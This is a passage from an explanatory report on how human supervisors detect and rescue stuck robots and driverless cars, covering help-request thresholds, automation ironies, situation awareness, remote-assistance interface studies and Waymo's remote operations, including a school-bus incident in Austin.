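The alert reduced unnecessary interventions by making people more reluctant to intervene, whether the car was stuck or only waiting. It didn't help them tell the two apart. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a needless call wastes a minute of a colleague's time and a missed one leaves passengers stranded on a junction, it may be better for people to intervene a little too readily.

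Bogg and Birrell attribute the result to a bias towards action, in which an unresolved situation bothers people and doing something feels more responsible than waiting. A simpler explanation is that the test removed the alert by displaying the wrong status. Participants had learned that green meant "not stopped", so a green border around a car that had been standing for most of a minute was a sign of a fault. Repeating the test without coloured borders would show which explanation is right.

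People also intervened more the longer a car stood still, with a correlation of 0.83 between duration and the share of people who stepped in. According to the timing calculation, this is the right approach, provided that the supervisor knows what kind of stop it is. Of the unnecessary interventions, 54 percent happened while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average. Another 22 percent happened at traffic lights, where stops lasted 21 seconds on average. Suppose again that a stopped car has an even chance of being stuck and that harmless stops end at a constant rate. After 30 seconds, the chance that the stop is harmless is still 34 percent if such stops average 45 seconds, but only 19 percent if they average 21. Several participants asked for a view inside the car or messages about the passengers, which would have let them tell which kind of stop it was.

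The car's message influenced participants most. When a car asked for help, they gave it 92 percent of the time, and when it didn't ask, they left it alone 94 percent of the time. The quality of the supervision therefore depends largely on the quality of the requests. The 94 percent figure isn't evidence of blind trust, because most cars that didn't ask needed no help.

Bogg and Birrell recommend that a car should confirm when everything is going to plan and display no message when it is unsure. This is risky because a broken connection also produces no message. An explicit "unsure" message would avoid this ambiguity, but they did not test one.

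### How a system can decide to ask

A system needs a rule for when to ask, and the usual approach is to compare its uncertainty with a threshold. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) works through the case of a robot that has failed at something and has a guess about the cause. It can carry out the repair that matches its guess, or ask a person one question before acting. Let *p* be the probability that the guess is right. In the main example, a repair costs 1 unit, choosing the wrong repair adds 10, and a question costs 3. Acting at once then has an expected cost of

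1 + 10(1 − *p*) = 11 − 10*p*.

The person isn't always right either. The example assumes that the answer is correct 80 percent of the time, useless 15 percent of the time (the robot then relies on its own guess) and wrong 5 percent of the time. Asking therefore costs

3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10*p*) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5*p*.

If a robot's guess is right 40 percent of the time, its expected loss is 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80 percent, the losses are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The two losses are equal at about 59 percent.

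The threshold depends heavily on the penalty for asking a question. If the penalty is 1 unit, the robot should ask whenever it is less than 82 percent certain of its guess. If the penalty is 6, the threshold drops to 24 percent, and if it is 10, the robot should never ask. A fixed confidence threshold is therefore wrong most of the time in a control room, where the same supervisor may be idle one minute and driving another robot the next. The system would need at least a rough signal of how busy the supervisor is.

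Another way to account for interruptions is to require more uncertainty before asking again soon after a question. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) tries to infer a person's goal from what they do and say. It measures its uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one goal is certain and highest when all goals are equally likely. In effect, the robot asks a question when its entropy, as a share of the maximum, exceeds a threshold that represents the burden of interrupting. This threshold is high immediately after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum.

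Suppose the robot asks a question only when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold, which falls over time from 90 percent of the maximum uncertainty to 50 percent. If two of four possible goals have a probability of 40 percent each and the other two have 10 percent each, the uncertainty is 86 percent of the maximum. The robot waits at first, then asks once the threshold drops below 86 percent. If one goal has a probability of 85 percent and the other three have 5 percent each, the uncertainty is only 42 percent, and the robot goes ahead without asking.

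The seriousness of a possible mistake should also matter. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that a slightly uncertain action may be worth trying if the robot can undo it, but the same uncertainty is unacceptable before an irreversible step. In the repair example, if a wrong repair added only 2 units instead of 10, the robot would do better to act than to ask, even if its guess were certain to be wrong, because asking alone adds 3. The survey also notes that a system that asks whenever its confidence drops is hardly autonomous.

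A system that asks for help too often wastes its supervisor's time. In the earlier example of a robot that crosses 1,000 stretches of ground, 49 of its 67 calls for help were false alarms. At 30 seconds each, these would take almost 25 minutes to answer. A supervisor who has answered several pointless calls may also be slower to answer the next one. *PACT* (2026) compares ways for an assistant to decide when to ask a person a question. Methods that rarely asked sometimes did worse because they acted without knowing what the person wanted. Methods that had learned when a question was worthwhile made the best trade-offs, reaching high accuracy without asking the most questions.

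All these rules assume that the system's confidence is about right. If the robot with the 59 percent threshold assigns 80 percent confidence to guesses that are right only 40 percent of the time, it acts at an expected cost of 7.0, compared with 5.4 for asking. Worse, it never asks in the situations where it is most mistaken.

### Letting either side start

Letting the system ask for help and also letting the supervisor step in unasked covers more kinds of failure than either alone. The robot in the third tunnel was moving normally when it chose the wrong branch, so an alert triggered by standing still would not have gone off. It also would not have gone off for the rubbish-collecting robot, which kept searching for an object without detecting that it had dropped it. In both cases, only a person who was watching could have started the help. But a request from the system can reach a supervisor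 who is looking at a different robot or hesitates to interfere.

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) tested help requests from a robot exploring a real space. Its software predicts how well the robot would do alone and how much a person's help would add, and it sends more alerts when it expects help to be useful. These predictions come close to estimating both sides of the timing calculation. In a user study, the learned alerts led to better exploration and a lower workload for the supervisor than either alerts triggered by a fixed threshold or no alerts, which left the supervisor to notice trouble unaided.

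However, people trusted the threshold alerts slightly more. The researchers attribute this to the alerts' triggers, such as a robot stopping, which match what people already see as signs of failure. A learned alert that comes early enough to be useful may arrive while the robot is still moving and nothing on the screen looks wrong, and the supervisor then has to decide whether to believe it.

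## What does the supervisor need to see?

A supervisor who takes over a stuck robot may have only watched it for the past hour. Watching gives people no practice in handling the robot and often leaves them with only a rough understanding of what it is doing. A well-designed display can give them some of the knowledge they lack, but it can't replace practice.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers who consider the operator unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. When a person has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the job takes more skill than usual, and Bainbridge argued that automation erodes this skill.

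Manual control gets worse without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while an inexperienced one makes it overshoot and swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of only watching, a formerly experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner and have trouble telling whether a fault or their own clumsiness is causing the swings.

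Operators also forget how the plant works, because people recall best what they use often. They learn it properly only by trying things and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a weak substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

Someone who takes over suddenly also lacks current knowledge of the process. An operator in manual control keeps in mind the results of predictions and decisions about the process rather than the raw readings, and this knowledge takes time to build up. Some operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A robot's supervisor responding to an alert may have only seconds to do the same.

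People are also poor at watching for problems that rarely occur. According to the experiments Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

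A supervisor who frees a robot 20 times a shift gets plenty of practice, but one who does it twice a year gets almost none. The most successful automated systems may therefore need the most investment in training. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice if manual control is unrealistic.

*Ironies of Automation* is an argument based on other people's studies, not an experiment. The half-hour limit may not apply to a moving robot, because its camera picture keeps changing. The point about current knowledge applies more directly because it doesn't depend on boredom. Someone who has spent five minutes rescuing one robot can be fully alert and still know nothing about another that has just stopped.

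### Out of the loop

Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied aviation accidents, divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending the current situation and projecting what will happen next (MITRE, 2021). A person can manage one level and fail at the next. The supervisor of the tunnel robot may see that it has stopped beside a wall but not understand that its planner treats the gap ahead as closed. Or the supervisor may understand this but not foresee that the robot will turn round and drive back to the entrance.

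The out-of-the-loop problem is that people struggle to notice a failure and take over when a machine has been doing the work. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it with a navigation task. People worked with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, until it failed and they had to decide for themselves. Lower awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept.

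Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it. If so, adding readings to the screen won't solve the problem. The supervisor has to do something with the information, such as choosing which tunnel the robot should search next.

*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) tested ten ways of dividing work between person and computer. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. They eliminated the most when the computer helped carry out the actions but left the strategy to them. A waypoint interface divides the work in a similar way. However, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) found that people recovered less well when the automation failed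 if they had not been doing the task themselves.

A later experiment at Idaho National Laboratory found the same trade-off. In *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015), people ran a simulated chemical plant at four levels of automation. More automation improved performance in normal operation, but it reduced awareness and made people worse at handling faults. At the level where people could choose which tasks to delegate to the computer, they did better in normal operation than people who only picked from its suggestions, but they were no more aware and no better at handling faults.

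A NASA lecture argues for transparency, meaning displays that help people understand what the automation is doing. These displays are meant to help people cope better with failures without losing the benefits of automation, which the slides describe as a possible "free lunch".

### Having the information and not using it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine reports or recommends even when other available information contradicts it. Suppose the tunnel robot's map shows a wall where the camera shows only dust. A supervisor lacks awareness if they never look at the camera picture, but has automation bias if they see the dust and still trust the map. In both cases, the supervisor leaves the robot where it is. The designer could address the lack of awareness by putting the camera picture next to the map, but a supervisor with automation bias needs a reason to doubt the map,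 such as a note that the sensor often registers dust as a solid object.

Researchers can tell the two apart by pausing a simulation and asking people what they know, a method Kaber and Endsley used to measure awareness. Someone who can describe the dust but still reports a dead end has enough information.

Too much trust can also cause a loss of awareness. In 1987, a Northwest Airlines jet crashed on take-off in Detroit, killing all but one person on board. The crew had not set the wing flaps correctly, and the system that should have warned them didn't work. According to Kaber and Endsley, the crew relied on the warning instead of checking the flaps themselves. A supervisor can make the same mistake with a robot that normally asks for help, by looking at it only when it asks.

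### Five things to know before helping

The supervisor needs to know five things when rescuing a stuck system. The table shows them for the robot that stopped in front of a wide wall.

| What the supervisor needs to know | The robot at the wall | What the screen could show |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | Close to the middle of the wall | Its position on the map and the age of the camera picture |
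| What it is trying to do | Reach a goal on the far side | The goal and the current route |
| Why it stopped | The pull of the goal and the push of the wall cancel out | "Trapped by wall", with the sensor readings behind this diagnosis |
| What it will do next | Stay there | "No further attempt planned" |
| What the supervisor's input will change | A waypoint past the end of the wall frees it, but a nearer one may not | The predicted route, before the supervisor confirms the waypoint |

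The last row matters because a sensible-looking correction can fail, as the waypoint at (3,5) did in the worked example. The supervisor can't foresee this by looking at the wall, but the software could calculate the route in advance.

People can also misjudge how a machine will interpret their input. In 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. According to training slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, the crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees.

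Some of this information should be visible before the robot stops. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a growing fault by correcting for it until the fault becomes too large to correct. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine, so the pilot didn't notice the problem. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. A robot with a slipping track may likewise stay on course by steering harder and harder. A supervisor who sees only its position will think nothing is wrong, but a display of the steering correction would reveal the fault.

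### Alerts and indicators

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared visual information with vibration alerts. Eighteen people at Cranfield University monitored a simulated driverless car and a simulated drone. After about ten seconds, up to three other vehicles or drones closed in from different directions. Participants either watched four camera views, wore a vest that vibrated at a point matching the direction of each threat, or had both. These three setups and the two kinds of vehicle made six conditions.

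After each trial, participants rated their workload, the demands of the situation, the attention they had available and how well they understood what was happening. The researchers combined the last three into an awareness score.

| Display | Awareness, car | Awareness, drone | Workload, car | Workload, drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 21.3 | 16.0 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Vest only | 23.7 | 21.5 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
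| Both | 25.5 | 21.5 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

Awareness was higher with the vest alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.77) and with the vest and cameras together (*g* = 0.80) than with the cameras alone. Hedges' *g* measures the difference between two means in standard deviations, and 0.8 counts as large. Ratings of understanding rose significantly only when people had both (*g* = 0.86 compared with cameras alone). Workload did not differ significantly between the displays (partial eta squared = 0.04), but the study was too small to rule out a modest increase.

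The awareness scores measure how aware people felt. Participants also reported how many threats they had noticed and where the threats came from, but the published analysis doesn't cover how often these reports were right. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which this type of questionnaire reflected people's confidence more than their knowledge.

The comparison also gave the vest an advantage, because each vibration pointed to a threat that the software had already identified, while people with only the cameras had to find threats themselves. A flashing marker on the camera picture might have helped just as much. Nobody had to intervene, so it is unclear whether the vest would improve the help that supervisors give. A vibration can direct the supervisor's attention to a robot, but it doesn't show why the robot stopped.

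*An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) tested indicators that interpret sensor readings for the operator. A wheeled robot followed a planned route through a mock disaster site, and the operator could switch to manual driving at any time. Operators had five minutes to find victims and bring the robot to the end point, while also comparing pairs of three-dimensional shapes. In one of their two runs, the screen displayed scores from 0 to 1 for laser sensor noise, radiation and signs of human activity, and the system sounded a warning when a score rose. The noise score comes closest to explaining a failure, because heavy noise can disable the robot's navigation.

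The analysis covered 14 of the 16 people recruited. With the indicators, they switched control modes faster when the situation changed (*r* = 0.57), reported a lower workload (*r* = 0.72) and trusted their own awareness more (*r* = 0.58). The researchers count an *r* above 0.5 as a strong effect. However, the indicators did not significantly help people find more victims, do better on the shapes or reach the end point more often.

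Ruan and colleagues tested 12 measures without correcting for the number of tests. Under a strict correction, a result would need a p-value of about 0.004 or less, and even the workload result, at 0.007, doesn't meet that threshold. The researchers call the study exploratory, and its results are best treated as ideas for further testing. The warning sound may also explain the faster switching, because it marked the moment the situation changed, which is when the researchers had recommended manual driving during training.

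### Showing the route

To choose a correction, the supervisor also needs to know where the robot plans to go. In *Human Preferred Augmented Reality Visual Cues for Remote Robot Manipulation Assistance*, Unni Krishnan, Lin and Li (2023) let 18 people choose which graphics to overlay on the camera picture. The participants used a robot arm to move an object round an obstacle and into a container, with four levels of help from the robot.

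When participants steered the robot arm themselves, all 18 wanted graphics that marked possible collisions and showed whether the gripper was in the right position. When they only supervised, 16 wanted to see the planned path, but 15 turned off the collision graphics and 14 turned off the gripper graphics. Most thought these graphics were unnecessary because the robot would avoid collisions and position the gripper itself.

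At first, after watching a video of the graphics, most participants had wanted obstacle and target graphics even for supervision. Asking people what they want before they have used a system may therefore lead to a cluttered screen. But participants made their final choices after trying a set recommended by experienced users, so some may have deferred to that recommendation.

The study is mainly about preferences. With the recommended graphics, mental workload estimated from pupil size was significantly lower in shared control, but the researchers don't report the effect size. They give a Cohen's *d* of −1.05 (another measure in standard deviations) when checking the sample size, but don't link it to a particular comparison.

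These preferences may be a poor guide to what people need in a rescue, because the experiment didn't include any deliberate failures. An obstacle that the robot usually avoids becomes important when the robot has stopped in front of it. Bainbridge warned that a display ideal for normal conditions can hide abnormal ones as they develop. The screen could stay simple while the robot is moving and show obstacles when it stops, but operators need time to shift from monitoring to controlling, and Bainbridge suspected that a sudden change of display would cause similar trouble. Adding obstacles to a map that stays in the same place should be less disruptive than replacing the whole screen.

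A route can also help someone who is steering by hand. In a second experiment in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, eight people steered a robot arm around obstacles until its camera lined up with a marker. After six attempts without guidance, they watched demonstrations of two routes and tried to copy them. One led directly to the end position, and the other went through three waypoints.

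People took 40.1 seconds less on average with the waypoint route than without guidance (95 percent confidence interval 26.3 to 55.9 seconds). The published p-value of 0.016 implies that all seven people in this comparison were faster. But the guided attempts always came after the unguided ones, so practice may explain much of the gain. A fairer test would give half of the participants guidance from the start.

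Guidance also caused some trouble at first. Everyone succeeded on the sixth attempt, but failures returned on the seventh, when people began copying a route. The researchers suggest that participants may have focused more on imitating the route than on avoiding risks. Participants soon stopped copying the waypoint route closely, and their own paths averaged 373 millimetres, compared with 755 for the route. They seem to have learned to break a complicated movement into simpler steps. They had to remember the demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show whether a route displayed on the screen would have helped more.

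### When the robot gives a reason

A route shows what the robot plans to do, but not why it has stopped. In Bogg and Birrell's study of driverless cars, people mostly followed the cars' messages, which always included the reason for the stop. The study didn't test messages without reasons, so the results don't show how much the reasons improved people's decisions.

The value of an explanation depends on how often it is right and whether the supervisor can check it. Suppose a robot stops 100 times. The supervisor alone would identify the cause 70 times, and the robot's software identifies it 80 times. A supervisor who always accepts the robot's explanation will be right 80 times. One who accepts the correct explanations, spots half of the 20 wrong ones and finds the real cause in those cases will be right 90 times. But an expert who would be right 95 times alone would do worse by always accepting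 the robot's explanation.

A system's explanation of why it is stuck should come with evidence. The message "Path blocked" gives the supervisor little to check. If the system also shows the camera picture with the suspected obstacle outlined, the supervisor can see whether the obstacle is real or just dust.

Researchers could test whether explanations improve the help people give by making robots fail in several ways and providing a correct explanation, a wrong one or none. They would measure how often people chose the right correction and how long it took. The wrong explanations are needed to show how many people accept a reason without checking it. Asking participants whether they felt well informed would not reveal this.

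### When extra information slows the rescue

Every message takes time to read, and many don't change what the supervisor does. Suppose a message takes five seconds to read and prevents a 60-second mistake in one stop out of 20. It saves an average of three seconds per stop, which is less than the time it takes to read. If it prevents the mistake in one stop out of five, it saves an average of 12 seconds per stop and is worth reading.

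Checking a computer's decisions can also be more work than doing without the computer. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators performed worse with computer help because they made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer's. People who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than those who work out the actions themselves, and they get no practice in diagnosing problems.

Several alerts at once can confuse a supervisor. In pilot tests, Wang and colleagues found that vibrations sweeping across the vest worked well for a single threat but confused people when there were several, so they switched to short vibrations at single points. Bainbridge warned that a mass of flashing red lights confuses operators, and recommended that they not have to page between displays to make one decision. For a stuck robot, this means showing the map, the reason for the stop and the predicted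 effect of a correction on the same screen. Less urgent details, such as the full error log, can stay behind a button.

Even a short alert can delay people if they think they have to wait for it to finish. In the study by Ruan and colleagues, some participants listened to the whole three-second warning before switching to manual driving. The researchers suggest a vibration in the joystick instead, which the operator could feel while starting to steer.

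## How do remote staff free a stuck driverless car?

Remote staff usually free a driverless car by answering a query from its software or suggesting a path, and the car then drives on by itself. Engineers call this remote assistance. In remote driving, a staff member steers, accelerates and brakes from a distance.

Some kinds of help are hard to classify as either remote driving or remote assistance. If a person draws a line on a picture of the road and the car follows it, the person has chosen the route, but the car still controls its speed and avoids collisions. An earlier survey counted this as remote driving. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) counts it as remote assistance, partly because the person responds to a request and doesn't control the car's movements directly.

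Companies also differ in whether they let remote staff drive the car. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how remote staff help their vehicles, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published company replies. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, wrote that its remote staff never drive its cars, as did its competitor Zoox. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. Its operators can take over a stationary car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, so they can move it out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it.

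If a Waymo car has stopped in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained employee could use a remote tool to make it creep onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour with the steering at a fixed angle. A lagging connection is less dangerous at such low speeds. By February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

### What happens after a car asks for help

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares a request for help to phoning a friend. If, for example, a delivery lorry blocks a Waymo car's lane on a narrow street, the car stops and sends a request. Waymo's system assigns it to an available assistant with the right certificate, who looks at the scene and suggests a path around the lorry. The car checks the path against its own sensor readings and follows it if it seems safe. The assistant then returns to a common pool and waits for a request from another car. Waymo says that requests are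 answered in "a matter of seconds" on average.

The car checks a suggested route before following it, which can delay a manoeuvre. In a video that Waymo cites in its letter to Markey, a car waited before following a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. When the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, the remote assistant suggested rejoining the road, and the car did so.

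A car also keeps working on the problem while it waits. Waymo writes that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. This makes asking early much less risky than it was for the tunnel robot, whose supervisor could waste half a minute on a rescue the robot didn't need. If the lorry drives off, the car can continue, and the assistant has lost only a few seconds looking at the street.

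Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds between its cars and staff in the United States, and 250 milliseconds for staff abroad. The time staff need to think usually matters more than this network delay. If an assistant takes ten seconds to study a street and draw a path, a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second covers 50 metres in that time. The 500-millisecond round trip to staff abroad adds 2.5 metres. Either delay may leave the path out of date, so the car has to check it again before moving.

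Senator Edward J. Markey's office says in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) that other companies reported average one-way delays of 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. The office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no study or federal standard that sets a limit on delay for remote assistance.

### Three ways to help

A remote assistant can correct what the car perceives. If the car has mistaken a parked lorry for traffic waiting at a light, it will stay behind the lorry. Once the assistant classifies the lorry as a stationary obstacle, the car can plan its own way round. This doesn't help if the car has already identified the lorry as parked but would have to cross a solid line to pass it.

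The assistant can also draw a path for the car or choose one that the car proposes. Choosing is quicker, but at least one of the proposals has to be good. Choosing suits a car that can work out a route but isn't allowed to take it, or isn't confident enough. Drawing works even when the car has found no route.

The third option is to mark waypoints on the road, which the car connects into a path.

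### The Karlsruhe study

In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml compared three methods of helping a driverless car remotely: correcting its perception, drawing a path and setting waypoints. Eighteen people in Karlsruhe each used all three methods on the same six traffic situations. They sat in front of three screens, one above the other. The top screen played a film of the situation, such as a narrow street or a construction zone, and the middle one displayed information about the vehicle. The bottom screen showed a simplified view of the road from above, on which people marked their answer with a pen.

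| Average | Correcting perception | Drawing a path | Setting waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per request | 28.1 s | 33.6 s | 36.3 s |
| Workload (1–21) | 5.0 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Usability (higher is better) | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 |

Participants liked waypoints least and ranked drawing and correcting perception about equally. To correct perception, they pressed one of three buttons ("free", "static object" or "dynamic object"), which caused significantly less workload than the other two methods. They rated drawing as significantly more usable than waypoints. The methods did not differ significantly in time. Even the button method took 28 seconds, so participants probably spent most of their time working out what was happening on the road.

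Some participants found waypoints unclear. The interface had no rule for how many to set or how far apart to place them, so people had to guess.

Nick and colleagues go too far when they conclude that designers should disregard waypoints as an input method. The car in the film never responded to the input, so participants couldn't see how it would have connected their waypoints, and the researchers didn't measure whether the answers would have freed it. They also write that a follow-up study should have at least 36 participants.

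An eye tracker recorded which screens participants looked at, but the published findings on which information was useful come from their ratings. All participants gave the front camera view the top score of 7. The mirrors averaged 5.0, the map 1.7 and information about passengers 1.2. None of the situations required information about passengers, so its low score is weak evidence of how useful it would be with real taxis.

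### Up to four cars at once

Colley and colleagues had 23 people guide simulated cars through motorway roadworks, with one to four cars needing help at the same time. Participants had two minutes to help them all. They used a mouse to draw paths (trajectory guidance), set waypoints, or choose from up to three paths the system suggested (path planning).

| | Choosing a path | Setting waypoints | Drawing a path |
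|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (20-point scale) | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Usability (0–100) | 82 | 65 | 58 |
| Minimum inputs per car without zooming out | 3 | 7 | 10 |

People clearly liked choosing a suggested path best, then setting waypoints, then drawing a path. They resolved the fewest requests when drawing, and the gap widened sharply when four cars needed help. The last row of the table explains much of this. Without zooming out, a person helping four cars would have to draw at least 40 pieces of path in 120 seconds, or one every three seconds. Choosing from suggested paths would take only 12 choices, or one every ten seconds.

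The simulation favoured suggested paths because at least one was always suitable. Real software sometimes gets stuck because it can't find a good path, in which case its suggestions won't help. Colley and colleagues recommend suggested paths as the default, with waypoints as the fallback. This is sensible, although they didn't test how quickly people notice that every suggestion is wrong.

The paper concludes that people were most satisfied with two simultaneous requests, but its figures show they were significantly less satisfied with two than with one. Lower scores on its satisfaction scale are better, and the average was −0.86 for one request and −0.47 for two. The same confusion about the scale seems to explain why the summary reports "lower satisfaction" with suggested paths, which had the best score of the three methods.

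### Why waypoints won elsewhere

In Baker and colleagues' experiment with a delayed connection, all 34 participants preferred setting waypoints to steering the robot themselves. Those were the only two options, and every steering correction took effect a second late. Neither of the car studies included direct control. Waypoints can easily be better than a joystick but worse than a button that accepts a ready-made path.

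Waypoints also save less work on a road than in an open space, where a robot can take any safe route to a waypoint and one point is often enough. In Colley and colleagues' simulation, the points formed the path itself, so people had to set enough of them to guide the car through the correct lanes, which was much like drawing the path.

Drawing did better than waypoints in Karlsruhe but worse in the motorway simulation. The different tools and distances probably contributed. A short detour around one obstacle is easy to draw with a pen on a touchscreen, but hundreds of metres of lane are tedious to trace with a mouse. Some participants in the simulation complained that drawing was imprecise and slow. To test this explanation, researchers would have to give people the same route with both tools.

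### Waymo's remote assistants

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any given time for about 3,000 cars in February 2026. About half of Waymo's assistants work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines. The assistants' simpler tasks include checking whether a car is clean or whether someone is still inside. They also suggest paths around obstacles. A team based entirely in the United States deals with collisions, police and towing.

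Assistants can give information and advice, which the car can reject. They can't steer the car or start driving it remotely. They respond when a car sends a request, rather than watching cars for signs of trouble.

All assistants need a driving licence, but those in the Philippines need only a Philippine one. Markey's office calls this a safety risk because road rules differ between countries. Waymo responds that it trains these assistants in local road rules and that they don't handle the most complex cases. Assistants must pass a test for each type of request before answering real ones, and they train partly on recordings of real events. Waymo retrains everyone every six months and withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake.

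None of the seven companies told Markey how often its staff intervene. Waymo argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve most requests without an answer from staff. That is a fair objection to the raw number, but Markey also asked what share of sessions changed the car's driving plan, which would be a much better measure of how much the cars depend on people. Waymo withheld that share as a trade secret.

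In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme, including a visit of several days to one of its centres. According to Waymo, the audit confirmed that the company follows the industry's guidelines and that its staff assist the cars but don't drive them remotely. Waymo's account of the audit doesn't include how often assistants give wrong answers.

### The school bus in Austin

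In at least one recorded case, remote staff gave a driverless car a wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). It happened in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet determined the cause.

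A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first to stop. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed, and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed, but nobody crashed.

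Markey's office asked whether the assistant held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither is a likely explanation. The assistant was in Michigan, so Waymo's policy for overseas staff did not apply, and the typical delay from there is 150 milliseconds. The stop arms were out before and after the assistant answered, so a slightly older picture would also have shown them out.

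In its account, the NTSB doesn't explain why the assistant answered "No". The wording of the car's question may have contributed, because it combined two questions. A person could answer "No" because the vehicle was not a school bus or because its signals were off, and the answer didn't indicate which. Two separate questions would have made a mistake easier to detect, because the car could have compared "not a school bus" with the bus's shape and colour, or "signals off" with the next few seconds of video. Time pressure may also have contributed, since Waymo judges its assistants on speed as well as accuracy.

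### Who checks the human?

The companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office argues that the school-bus case casts doubt on this, and it does. A car can compare a suggested path with its sensor readings and refuse to drive into a cyclist. But the road past the bus may well have been clear, and the danger depended on what the flashing lights meant. The car had requested help interpreting the lights because its software was uncertain about them, so it had little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

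A car can still combine the answer with its own estimate. Suppose its software puts the chance of an active school bus at 60 percent, and assistants answer such questions correctly 95 percent of the time. After a "No", the chance is still

0.6 × 0.05 / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95) ≈ 0.07.

A 7 percent risk may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a short detour, but not if children may be crossing the road. A second "No" from another assistant would reduce the risk to about 0.4 percent if the two made their mistakes independently. If glare from the sun hid the lights from the camera, both could make the same mistake, and the second opinion would add little.

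The car could also accept a "Yes" at once, since a mistaken "Yes" only keeps it waiting, but ask for a "No" to be confirmed. Waymo logs every interaction and audits samples, but these checks come too late to correct a wrong answer before the car acts on it.

Software alone hasn't been reliable here either. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, Waymo acknowledged that its cars had stopped for school buses and then moved off before the buses' lights were turned off and their stop arms withdrawn. Waymo updated the software, but most of the violations behind a new NHTSA inquiry in November 2026 happened after the company said it had deployed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Around stopped school buses, the car and the remote assistant each need a check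 that doesn't depend on the other.

### When someone has to move the car

Remote staff can sometimes move a driverless car out of the road after an accident. According to the NTSB, when a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. The child reported minor injuries.

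In other cases, a person at the scene has to take over. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a police officer in Austin moved a Waymo car by driving it manually. He took about 30 seconds to get into the driver's seat, then nearly a minute, while in contact with Waymo, to switch off the automated system and drive to a nearby car park. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes. The Spokesman-Review reported that after a power cut in San Francisco, residents shared pictures of driverless cars being taken away on flatbed trucks.

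The officer avoided the usual drawbacks of remote driving because he could see the street for himself and the car responded to the wheel immediately. But he had to leave his other work during an emergency, so a stuck car is a bigger problem for police and fire crews than the traffic delay suggests. Tesla says one reason for allowing remote driving is that its operators can move a car without waiting for emergency workers or Tesla staff to arrive. Waymo's staff could suggest a path to a car, but if the car rejected it, they would need someone on the street.

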